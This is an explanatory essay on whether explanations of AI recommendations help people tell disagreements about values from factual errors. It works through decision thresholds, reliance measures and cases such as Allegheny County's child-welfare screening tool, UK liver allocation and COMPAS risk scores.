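# Can explanations help people detect value disagreement rather than factual error?

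## Two ways to disagree with an AI's recommendation

Many AI systems that advise people on decisions show explanations, meaning any information displayed beside a recommendation about why the system made it. Designers add explanations to help the person who makes the final decision oversee the system. That person has to catch the AI's mistakes and also notice when it weighed the considerations differently than they would.

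Suppose a parent earns $70,000 a year and asks a chatbot whether to accept a job that pays $85,000 but takes ten more hours a week away from the family. The chatbot recommends accepting. The parent might reject this advice because the chatbot has the salary wrong. The firm is offering $75,000, and the other $10,000 is a bonus that nobody has promised. The parent might also reject the advice even if every figure is correct, because the chatbot gives less weight to family time than the parent does.

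A raise of $15,000 for 500 hours comes to $30 for each hour away. Suppose the chatbot's advice amounts to valuing an hour with family at $20. A parent who also values it at $20 should accept a $15,000 raise but refuse a $5,000 one, which comes to $10 an hour, so the bad advice results entirely from the wrong salary. A parent who values the hour at $50 should refuse either raise, so correcting the salary doesn't change what they should do. Few parents would price their evenings like this, and a real offer involves more than money and hours, but any advice to accept or refuse implies some trade-off between pay and family time.

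The wrong salary is a factual error, meaning that the AI is wrong about how things are or what will happen, by a standard that does not depend on what the user cares about. In a value disagreement, the AI and the user would choose differently even if they agreed on all the facts, because they weigh the considerations differently. The weight of a consideration is how much it counts in a decision relative to the others. Weights matter when there is a tradeoff, a choice that gains on one consideration and loses on another. If one job had both better pay and shorter hours, the parent would have little to weigh.

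In the 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson built an ethical theory on this distinction, between what he called "disagreement in belief" and "disagreement in attitude", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. In one of Stevenson's examples, a boy named John agrees with his mother about the dangers of football but wants to play anyway. The encyclopedia adds the case of two medical researchers who agree that two treatments may each cure a different disease, but disagree about which disease should get the limited funding. More evidence about the treatments would not settle their disagreement. Most real arguments mix the two kinds. A union and a company in a wage dispute want different things, and they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen. Attitudes also determine which facts are worth disputing, according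 to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press that draws on Stevenson's work. For example, a parent who did not mind long hours would have no reason to check the chatbot's estimate of them.

The topic of a sentence does not show whether people who disagree with it will dispute its values or its facts. To study cases where verdicts and reasons diverge, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, wrote several replies to a dilemma very close to the one above, in which a parent must choose between a promotion and time with their children. One reply recommends the promotion because the extra money will let the parent care for the children in the long run. A parent who rejects that advice may fully share its concern for the family but doubt the factual claim that money does children more good than a parent's presence.

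### Why the difference matters for the user

If the disagreement comes from a factual error, the parent can give the chatbot the figures from the offer letter and ask again, and the new advice may well be worth following. If it comes from a difference in values, the parent has to decide. The chatbot's facts are still useful, but its recommendation suits only someone with other priorities. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction more generally in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, where they write that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, while conflicting interests may require negotiation. They add that a disagreement need not mean anyone has made an error, since people may legitimately rank values differently.

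Confusing the two causes problems in both directions. A parent who mistakes a value disagreement for a factual error will recheck the salary and the commute, find them correct, and may conclude that the advice is sound. If the parent instead mistakes a factual error for a value disagreement, they will ignore the advice but still believe the wrong salary figure, and may later use it when applying for a mortgage.

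People can let others influence them and still decide for themselves. Stevenson thought that people who have a disagreement in attitude could exchange aims and influence each other, to the benefit of both. The chatbot's advice might lead the parent to see that money worries were already spoiling the evenings at home. The parent still needs to know that a question of priorities is open, and not mistake the chatbot's answer to it for a fact.

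That mistake is easy to make in medicine because the adviser does know more than the patient. *Computer knows best?* (2019) examines Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, and suggests that the value judgements in such a system may be fixed and covert. Two patients with the same tumour and prognosis can reasonably want different treatments if one cares most about living longer and the other about avoiding side effects. A single recommended treatment suits at most one of them, and neither can tell which from the recommendation alone.

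### The usual experiment and its answer key

Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions follow a sequence that psychologists first used to study advice between people. A participant decides on a case, sees the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, and then decides again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found a sequence of this kind in 20 of them. Researchers ask for the initial decision because without it they cannot tell a participant who followed the advice from one who would have given the same answer anyway.

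*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical experiment. Participants read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or fake. After each judgement they saw the AI's answer, and one group also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. Participants could then change their answer, and they earned 12 cents for every correct decision. The researchers knew which reviews were fake because crowd-workers had written those reviews on request.

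Such experiments measure reliance, which is what people do with the advice, as distinct from trust, which is how they feel about the adviser. Overreliance is following the AI when one should not have. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues turned this into a measure that many later experiments use. They set aside the cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start, which leaves four possible outcomes:

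| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the AI | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the AI | Overreliance |

Two ratios summarize a participant's record. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first two rows where the participant switched to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the last two rows where the participant kept their own right answer. Both range from 0 to 1, and a participant who scored 1 on both would have distinguished good advice from bad every time. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same four outcomes, and the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) still splits its trials by whether the AI was correct.

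Every row of the table requires a right answer. Suppose the parent first decides to stay in the old job, then reads the chatbot's advice and accepts the new one. If the chatbot had the salary wrong, this is overreliance. If the chatbot had the facts right and only weighed salary against family time differently from the parent, the table has no row for it, because nobody can mark the parent's first decision right or wrong without saying how much an hour with the family is worth. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that the common measures depend on a known correct answer, and that career guidance and relationship advice have no clear benchmark.

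The answer key also depends on more than facts. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) point out that the best action depends on a scoring rule, which assigns a payoff to each combination of action and outcome. They imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Under one rule, booking earns 0.5 points if the flight is on time and loses 1 if it is late, while not booking loses 0.5 if the flight is on time and earns 0.8 if it is late. With a 40% chance of delay, the expected score is −0.1 for booking and +0.02 for not booking, so the right answer is not to book. A simpler rule takes away 50 cents for either mistake, booking a late flight or not booking an on-time one, and at the same 40% the right answer is to book. The decision threshold, the probability above which a person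 or a system decides to act (here, to avoid the flight), is a 36% chance of delay under the first rule and 50% under the simpler one, although nothing about the flight has changed.

Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers tell participants the scoring rule, "to reduce heterogeneity in their choice of action". That is good advice for a study of how well people use information, since answers from participants with different goals can't be compared. But it also removes value disagreement from the experiment, because everyone receives the same priorities and anyone who departs from them is counted as performing badly. Schemmer and colleagues justify their interest in appropriate reliance partly by arguing that the goals of AI advisers and their users increasingly coincide, because people seeking advice can have an adviser designed around their own goals. That argument doesn't apply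 to the parent, who did not design the chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues instead propose judging reliance by whether the user reached their goal, checking days or weeks later if necessary. This lets the user set the standard, which suits the parent's case much better. But outcomes also depend on luck. In another of Hullman and colleagues' examples, someone takes an umbrella because of a forecast and the day stays dry, which doesn't make taking it a bad decision. And a parent who ends up content in the new job may never have noticed that the chatbot gave little weight to the evenings at home.

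### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. Examples are the highlighting in the hotel experiment and a chart showing that salary counts for the new job and commuting time counts against it. A contrastive explanation says how the chosen option differs from a rejected one, which answers the question in the title of *Why This, Not That?* (2026), a paper on recommender systems. A narrative explanation is a rationale written in ordinary language, such as one a language model produces. A side-by-side comparison of priorities shows the weights behind the AI's recommendation next to the user's own.

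Any of these explanations can be faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what determined the output. Mirsky and colleagues warn that people may accept a fluent rationale even if it doesn't identify the real basis of a recommendation.

### What a user needs in order to notice

To notice a value disagreement, the parent has to see that there was a tradeoff. An explanation might read: "Take the job. It pays $15,000 more, and the firm is growing." Both claims can be true, and a careful check would find no error, but the explanation leaves out the 500 hours. Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even when every disclosed fact is true.

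The parent also has to see how the AI weighed pay against family time. "The higher pay outweighs the longer hours" doesn't show how much the AI valued each hour. It would be equally true of a system that valued a family hour at $29 and one that valued it at nothing. The parent would learn much more from being told that the recommendation would flip at 750 extra hours a year, provided that the explanation was faithful. If it wasn't, the parent would be arguing with priorities that had no part in the recommendation.

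A parent cannot learn their own priorities from an explanation of the AI, however complete. Stevenson allowed for people who are uncertain in attitude, who want to decide whether they are for or against something but have not yet done so. Many people who ask for advice are presumably in that position. A parent who has never considered how much the evenings matter may simply adopt the chatbot's weighting. The initial decision recorded in the usual experiment is of limited help here, because it does not show the weights behind the choice.

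Finally, the parent has to compare the two sets of priorities, which must be stated in matching terms. A chart that rates "work-life balance" as moderately important is hard to compare with a wish to be home for dinner. Mirsky and colleagues want an explanation to let users find what a recommendation assumes, dispute it, and see how the advice changes. The parent would replace the chatbot's $20 an hour with $50 and see whether the recommendation stays the same. The facts have to stay fixed during the comparison, because a difference in verdicts alone does not show whether the facts or the priorities caused it. Stevenson described an onlooker who sees a chess expert open weakly against a novice and cannot tell whether the expert thinks the move is strong or is being kind.

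## How to tell a difference in values from a difference about facts

### The decision threshold

Many recommendations concern whether to act on a risk. A patient with a sore throat may have strep throat, a bacterial infection that antibiotics treat, or a viral infection that they do not. Let p be the probability of strep. If the patient has strep, taking antibiotics leaves them better off by some amount b. If they don't, taking antibiotics leaves them worse off by some amount c, because of the side effects. The expected gain from taking antibiotics is pb − (1 − p)c, which is positive when

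p > c / (b + c)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of b to c, so the units don't matter. Someone who thinks antibiotics do nine times as much good in a patient with strep as harm in a patient without it has a threshold of 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. The formula also reproduces the threshold in Hullman and colleagues' flight example. Under their first scoring rule, avoiding a late flight scores 1.8 points more than booking it, and avoiding an on-time flight scores 1 point less, which gives a threshold of 1/(1.8 + 1), or about 36%.

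The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in the 1970s. Their paper *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of running a test first, such as a throat swab, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, tests between them, and treats without testing above the higher one.

Suppose no strep test is available. An AI system estimates a 20% chance of strep and recommends antibiotics, because its designers set b:c at 9:1. Two patients refuse. Ana accepts the 20% estimate but minds side effects more than the designers did, so she sets the ratio at 3:1. Luis agrees with the designers' ratio but thinks he has the same cold as everyone in his office, so he puts the chance of strep at 5%.

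| | Chance of strep | b:c | Threshold | Expected gain from antibiotics (with c = 1) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20% | 9:1 | 10% | +1.0 | Take them |
| Ana | 20% | 3:1 | 25% | −0.2 | Refuse |
| Luis | 5% | 9:1 | 10% | −0.5 | Refuse |

The refusals look the same, but only Ana's is a value disagreement. Good evidence that the chance is 20% should change Luis's mind but would not change Ana's.

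Ana's and the AI's different weights lead them to different decisions only when the probability of strep lies between their thresholds of 10% and 25%. If the chance of strep were 5%, both would decide against antibiotics, and at 40% both would decide for them.

### What a feature attribution leaves out

A feature attribution for this recommendation might start from the 10% of sore-throat patients who have strep on average, then show that Ana's fever added 8 percentage points, her swollen glands added 7 and her cough subtracted 5, for a total of 20%. Such a chart could help Luis find a factual error, such as a fever that never occurred. If everything on it was right, he might reconsider his 5%.

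Ana could check every bar in the chart and find nothing to object to. If the designers had set the threshold at 25% instead of 10%, the chart would look exactly the same, but the system would have advised her against antibiotics. The chart doesn't show the threshold or that the designers chose it.

The same gap appears in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, where Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) work out how much an explanation could improve decisions. They formally define an explanation as a function of the model's inputs and prediction, and they specify the utility function, or scoring rule, separately. In one example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering it scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it scores a fixed amount ε between 0 and 1. In the terms used above, b is 1 − ε and c is ε, so the threshold is ε, which they set at 0.5 for demonstration.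 Highlighting on the patient's X-ray would show which areas raised the risk score, but the highlighting would be the same if ε were 0.1.

Some attributions measure how each input affects the final recommendation instead of the probability. Ana would then learn that her fever pushed the system towards antibiotics, but not how high the probability had to be before the system recommended them. A chatbot may not have a separate threshold, in which case the weight it gives to different outcomes can be seen only in the pattern of its advice across many cases. Designers can also build values into the prediction itself when they choose what to predict.

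### What one choice cannot reveal

If Ana refused antibiotics, her estimate of the probability that she had strep was below her threshold for treatment, but an observer can't work out either number from the refusal alone. She might think strep 20% likely and have a threshold of 25%, or think it 2% likely and have a threshold of 3%. The *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* maps treatment decisions with the clinician's estimate of the probability on one dimension and the patient's utility on the other. A decision only places the patient within a region of that map. To learn more, an observer has to hold either the probability or the utility fixed.

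A bet can show what someone believes separately from what they value, because the stakes are known sums of money. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagines someone who will offer odds of at most 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating. The odds show that this person thinks thick ice is four times as likely as thin ice. Watching the same person step onto the ice would show much less, because an onlooker doesn't know how much they mind getting wet. Bets are less reliable when the stakes are large. A person of moderate means who is that confident should be glad to bet $1 against $1, but might sensibly refuse to bet $1,000 against $1,000.

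One can also hold the beliefs fixed. In another of Jeffrey's examples, tests make it equally probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus and that a batch of roller-skate ball bearings is sound. An inspector might still pass the bearings and reject the vaccine. Because the probabilities are equal, the inspector must think a mistake about the vaccine would be worse.

The equivalent question for each sore throat patient is, "If the chance really were 20%, would you still refuse?" Ana would say yes and Luis would say no. This "even if" form of argument is old. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno argues that inquiry is hopeless because nobody can find what they do not already know. Socrates first disputes the chance of success by leading an untaught boy to a geometrical truth. He then argues that even if he is wrong about that chance, people should inquire because it will make them better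 and braver. Jeffrey reads this as a claim about utilities. If knowledge is worth 1,000 and the wasted effort counts as 1, inquiry is rational even when the chance of success is 0.001.

The "even if" question can miss a difference in values, however. A third patient, Mei, puts the chance of strep at 15% and sets b:c at 5:1, which gives her a threshold of about 17%, so she refuses. She would accept if she adopted either the AI's 20% estimate or its threshold alone, so her refusal depends on both differences. Asked about 20%, she would say that she no longer refuses, just as Luis would. Asking her about 15% as well would reveal the difference in weights, because at 15% the AI would still recommend antibiotics and she would still refuse them. It is therefore safer to ask a patient for two numbers, how likely they think strep is and how likely it would have to be before they took antibiotics.

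A threshold can also depend on beliefs about facts. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues give a formula for the lowest risk at which a preventive treatment is justified, 1/(NNT × RRR). NNT is the largest number of people someone is willing to treat to prevent one bad event, so it reflects their values. RRR is the share of such events that the treatment prevents, which is a matter of fact. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of strokes. A patient who would accept treating 50 people to prevent one stroke should take it if their own risk is above 1/(50 × 0.25), or 8%. For a patient who would accept treating only 20, the threshold is 20%. If the drug prevented half of strokes, these thresholds would fall to 4% and 10%, even though neither patient's values had changed.

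Ana's 3:1 ratio might likewise come from a belief that antibiotics barely help with strep, in which case her disagreement with the AI is factual after all. A good question therefore also includes the treatment's effects: "If the chance were 20%, and the antibiotics had the benefits and side effects the AI assumed, would you still refuse?"

People's answers also depend on the wording of the question. Hamm (2015), in *Benefit or Harm Framing Influences People’s Reported Threshold Probabilities*, asked about the same decision, antibiotics for strep throat, and found that the thresholds people reported depended on whether the question stressed benefits or harms. If a person gives a threshold of 8% under one wording and 25% under another, neither answer alone shows whether they disagree with an AI that uses 10%.

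### The Denver police bullets

In 1974 the Denver police department decided to replace its conventional round-nosed handgun bullets, which it argued too often failed to stop a person from firing back. Its chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which were supposed to flatten on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused far worse injuries. The city held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, helped end the dispute.

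Both sides had been arguing for or against particular bullets, which mixed up what a police bullet should do with what each bullet does. Hammond and Adelman separated the two questions. They asked the policymakers what mattered and arrived at three considerations: stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each one.

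The ratings showed that a bullet could be better at stopping people without being more harmful. Stopping effectiveness depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, while injury and harm to bystanders depended mostly on how deeply the bullet penetrated. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight these considerations, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The resulting scores pointed to a bullet that was better at stopping people than the standard one and less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police began using it.

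The experts' ratings greatly narrowed the remaining disagreement but did not resolve it. Switching from the old bullet to the new one required no tradeoff among the three considerations, so people with quite different priorities could all prefer the new one. Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and that any weighting would have picked one of those eight. The choice among the eight still depended on the weights, and making the weights equal was itself a value judgement. Because the ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost interchangeable, equal weights on all three considerations gave about two-thirds of the total weight to avoiding harm.

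Dawes also gives a mathematical reason why people with different weights so often make the same choices. Suppose two people score a set of options on two considerations, and one counts the first double while the other counts the second double. If the considerations are unrelated, the two people's total scores still have a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. But if options that do well on one consideration tend to do badly on the other, with a correlation of −0.8, the correlation between the totals falls to zero. A user might therefore be satisfied for a long time with an AI whose priorities differ from their own, until a decision involves a serious tradeoff.

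### Whether facts and values can be separated

*Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* argues that failing to separate fact from value in public policy wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes. The Denver hearings are a good example. But some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate the two cleanly, even an expert who tries to report only the facts.

The best-known argument for this doubt, which philosophers call the argument from inductive risk, comes from Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison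 than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements when they do science, and not only when they choose what to study or advise on policy.

The argument applies to the AI's 20%. The developers trained the AI on records of which past patients had strep, and some of those patients' swabs must have been hard to read. Developers who especially feared missing an infection might have counted the doubtful swabs as positive, which would raise the AI's estimates. If so, when Ana accepts the 20% as a fact, she also accepts a little of the developers' caution.

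Jeffrey replied that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses, and can instead report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. For example, someone might reasonably be sure enough that a batch of vaccine is free of live virus to give it to pet monkeys but not to children. A scientist who "accepted" the claim that the batch is free of live virus could not have chosen a level of certainty that suited both uses. On this view, the AI should report the 20% and let Ana apply her own threshold.

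Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and so has already made a value judgement about whether the evidence for that number was good enough. This is a fair point about the developers and their doubtful swabs. A probability can depend on value judgements, though their effect may not always be large enough to matter.

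The developers could test this by running the estimate both ways. Suppose it is 20% with the doubtful swabs counted as positive and 16% with them counted as negative. Both numbers are above the AI's 10% threshold and below Ana's 25% threshold, so her disagreement with the AI is about values either way. Mei's threshold of about 17% lies between the two estimates, so the way the developers count doubtful swabs could decide whether she takes antibiotics, and she would need to know how they count them. Separating facts from values can therefore be useful even when it is imperfect, as long as any values left in the estimate affect it too little to change the decision.

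Rudner thought scientists should still try to be objective, but he wanted them to be precise about their value judgements, because judgements they make unconsciously are outside scientific control. That is also a good argument for telling Ana that the AI's designers chose a threshold of 10%.

### Scoring whether people notice

To find out whether an explanation helps people notice a value disagreement, researchers have to ask them whether the AI weighed the considerations differently than they would. Counting how many people reject the advice isn't enough, because Ana and Luis both reject it. Researchers can score the answers using signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s to study how well people pick out faint signals from noise. An objection to the AI's weights is a hit if those weights differ from the user's and a false alarm if they match. If Ana complains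 that the AI is too ready to recommend antibiotics, that is a hit. The same complaint from Luis is a false alarm, because his weights match the AI's and he disagrees only about the 20%.

The hit rate is the share of cases with differing weights in which the user objects to the weights, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases with matching weights in which the user does so. A measure of sensitivity called d-prime, written d′, combines them:

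d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, or bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. A d′ of 0 means the user objects equally often whether or not the weights differ, and a higher d′ means the user distinguishes the two situations better. Researchers have to adjust rates of exactly 0% or 100% slightly, because z is infinite there.

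The measure matters because an explanation can raise the hit rate just by making people more suspicious. These invented results for two explanations show how:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 20% | 0.59 |
| Explanation A | 60% | 36% | 0.61 |
| Explanation B | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |

People catch 60% of the real differences with either explanation. But with explanation A, they also object much more often to weights that match their own, and they are hardly better at telling matching weights from different ones than with no explanation. Separating sensitivity from suspicion this way assumes that people's impressions of a difference follow bell curves of equal width, which is often only roughly true.

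The experiment needs cases like Luis's, in which the weights match and the disagreement comes from a factual error. If the AI's facts were always right, participants could score well by objecting to its weights whenever they would have chosen differently. The experiment also needs cases in which different weights lead to different decisions. When the chance of strep is 40%, Ana and the AI both favour antibiotics despite their different weights, so it is unclear whether her silence should count as a failure to notice the difference. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing cases in which the probability lies between the AI's threshold and the participant's.

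All of this requires an independent record of each participant's values. Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment could use one answer key for everyone, because whether a review was fake didn't depend on who read it. Here each participant needs their own key. A recommendation based on a 10% threshold might reflect the same weights as Luis's but different weights from Ana's. The researcher can't infer these keys from participants' objections, because every objection would then count as a correctly detected value disagreement by definition.

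The researcher should record what participants value before they see the AI's advice, since the advice might change what they care about. The questions should state the facts, as in the "even if" question to Ana, and Hamm's result is a reason to ask them in more than one wording. People often describe their own weights poorly, and random mistakes in the record will put some cases in the wrong group and pull d′ towards zero. A low score could mean that the explanation did not help or that the researcher was wrong about what the participants valued. Asking the same questions again a week later would help to tell which. If Ana's threshold is 25% one week and 10% the next, there is no stable difference between her and the AI for an explanation to reveal.

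## Value choices built into what a system predicts

Ana disagreed with the AI about when antibiotics are worth taking, but it did predict something she cared about, whether she had strep. Many systems predict something other than what their users most want to know. The designers of such a system make value choices before it is used, when they decide which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look and how to treat each input. Even if the prediction is accurate and the explanation correctly shows what raised or lowered it, the user may not learn that the designers had a choice.

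### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since 2016, workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates a risk score from the county's records on the people involved. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability that serious safety problems will lead a judge to order the child's removal from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and workers saw the higher of the two scores, on a scale from 1 to 20. If the removal score was 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report.

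Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw in the first 17 months with the scores the model should have produced. Workers sent investigators 66% of all reports flagged for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. The difference was larger when the fault made a family look safer than it should have. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Of the families they visited, investigators offered services to more than half in the first group and 15% in the second, which suggests that the workers had good reasons for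 their choices.

The workers could catch these errors because they had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's data system, where the correct figures still appeared. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave them a number without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but that workers might equally have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

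The study recorded what workers decided, not whether they suspected an error. A worker who ignored the score and relied on the call and the records would also depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones. But the workers as a group didn't ignore the score. Among reports that deserved a mandatory flag, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it.

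Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors at the same office and found a different kind of disagreement. The workers said they decided based on whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted what would happen over two years. One worker said that the risk of removal within two years had very little to do with immediate safety. Correcting the database would not have resolved this objection, because it applied equally to an accurate score.

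Two cases from the interviews show the difference between factual error and value disagreement. In one, workers overruled a high score that seemed to result mainly from a father's records. They knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the score was based on a mistaken picture of the household. In the other, a supervisor described high scores for teenagers reported only for skipping school. The supervisor did not consider truancy at 15 or 16 high risk. But the tool's prediction that such a teenager was likely to enter foster care within two years might have been correct. If so, the dispute was over whether that likelihood is a reason to investigate today.

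Workers needed to know what the score predicted and compare it with their own task to notice this second kind of disagreement. They could not have learned what it predicted from the phone call or the family's records. They also knew little about the tool itself, because the county withheld details such as the input weights, fearing that workers would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. Many wanted to know those weights, which would have helped them judge particular scores. But a worker who took "risk" to mean danger tonight could not tell from a complete list of weights that this was a misreading, and one supervisor worried that call workers were reading it that way.

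The designers chose the two-year period to make workers consider long-term risk as well as the immediate allegation. Some workers accepted that aim but did not know how to combine the score with their own judgement. Others thought calls should not be screened by long-term risk at all. In 2018 a deputy director of the department had described the workers' focus on the immediate allegation as a problem of trust, and said that getting them to believe the score was "a process". The deputy director was treating a value disagreement as doubt about the facts, since a worker could believe every score and still think that the hotline exists to find children who are in danger now.

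One call worker also objected that county involvement inevitably increases the chance of removal, since only the county can remove a child. This objection is partly factual, because if removals depend on how closely the county watches a family as well as on how the parents behave, a removal is an unreliable sign of harm, even for someone who cares only about the long term.

The workers' decisions would not have shown how many of them objected. Several followed high scores against their own judgement because they believed that managers were monitoring how often they overruled the tool. Kawakami and colleagues watched one worker change a recommendation from dismissing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score. The worker said, "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the level at which an investigation was mandatory.

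Another value choice in the tool is how to combine the scores of several children. The American Civil Liberties Union used county data to audit a later version. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old. Because the tool uses the highest score in the household, the call worker sees a high-risk family. The county could instead have shown all three scores, or only the score of the child the call was about.

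Using the highest score makes the county less likely to overlook a child in danger, but it also means investigating more families. This burden is uneven, since the high-risk group in the audit included 33% of Black households and 20% of other households. The county's reason for its choice is that its staff already had to assess every child in a report before the tool existed. But an explanation of the 15-year-old's score could be correct in every detail without showing the call worker that the five-year-old scored 5.

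### Five years of survival after a liver transplant

Two years was too long for many of the call workers, but when livers are allocated, five years can be too short for younger patients. Since 2018 the United Kingdom has offered most livers from deceased donors according to a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival after receiving a particular liver, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

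These invented figures for two patients show how the five-year limit works:

| | Survival without a transplant | Survival with a transplant | Total gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 3 years | 35 years | 32 years | 2 years |
| Patient aged 65 | 1 year | 12 years | 11 years | 4 years |

The younger patient would gain almost three times as many years, but the older one has the higher score. Both would survive all five years with a transplant, so the score depends only on how soon each would die without one. The 30 years that the younger patient could expect after the fifth year do not affect the score. The real score uses statistical estimates of survival instead of a single date of death, but the five-year limit has the same effect on anyone likely to live well beyond it.

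Choosing what to maximize is a value judgment. Before 2018, the United Kingdom offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients according to need. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated who would have received livers under three different rules. The first gave priority to patients who would die soonest without a transplant, the second to those who would live longest after one, and the third to those whose survival a transplant would extend the most. Survival data can show who would live longer under each rule, but not which rule is fairest.

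The five-year limit is harder to classify. Someone who thinks preventing imminent deaths matters most might defend it, and predictions further ahead are less certain. But the algorithm's aim was to maximize the years of life gained from transplants, according to *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024). The limit ignores most of a young patient's gain, so it is a design flaw given that aim, whatever weight one gives to age.

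Studies of the algorithm's output made concerns about the score public several years after it came into use. In 2023 *The Lancet* published *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, which argued that patients and clinicians should be able to understand how such a system reaches its results. The score combines seven facts about the donor with 21 about the recipient, so few people could work out the effect of any one of them unaided. Attia and colleagues then modelled how a patient's age affected their priority. They report that the scheme had redirected livers from younger patients to older ones and evened out death rates across age groups. They also report that it had reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list, so anyone who monitored only those deaths would have seen an improvement.

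An individual patient would have found this very hard to discover. Even an accurate chart of how all 28 inputs affected the 30-year-old's score would have the same weakness as the chart of Ana's symptoms. It could expose a factual error but not the five-year limit, which isn't an input and is the same for every patient. A more useful explanation would show her that she would rank above the 65-year-old if the score covered 20 years.

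### Youth in criminal risk scores

Sometimes the disputed value choice does concern an input. Many American courts use algorithms that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Young people are more likely to do so, which raises their scores. But judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive and more easily influenced, and so less to blame. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) argues that a judge who sees only a risk score may count youth against a defendant without realizing it.

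COMPAS is a commercial system whose formula is secret. In a study of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida, age alone accounted for 57% of the variation in COMPAS scores for violent reoffending, while all the measures of criminal history together accounted for about 20%. Eighteen-year-olds had scores twice as high, on average, as 40-year-olds. Some of this may reflect other inputs that correlate with age, such as unemployment, but young defendants receive higher scores either way.

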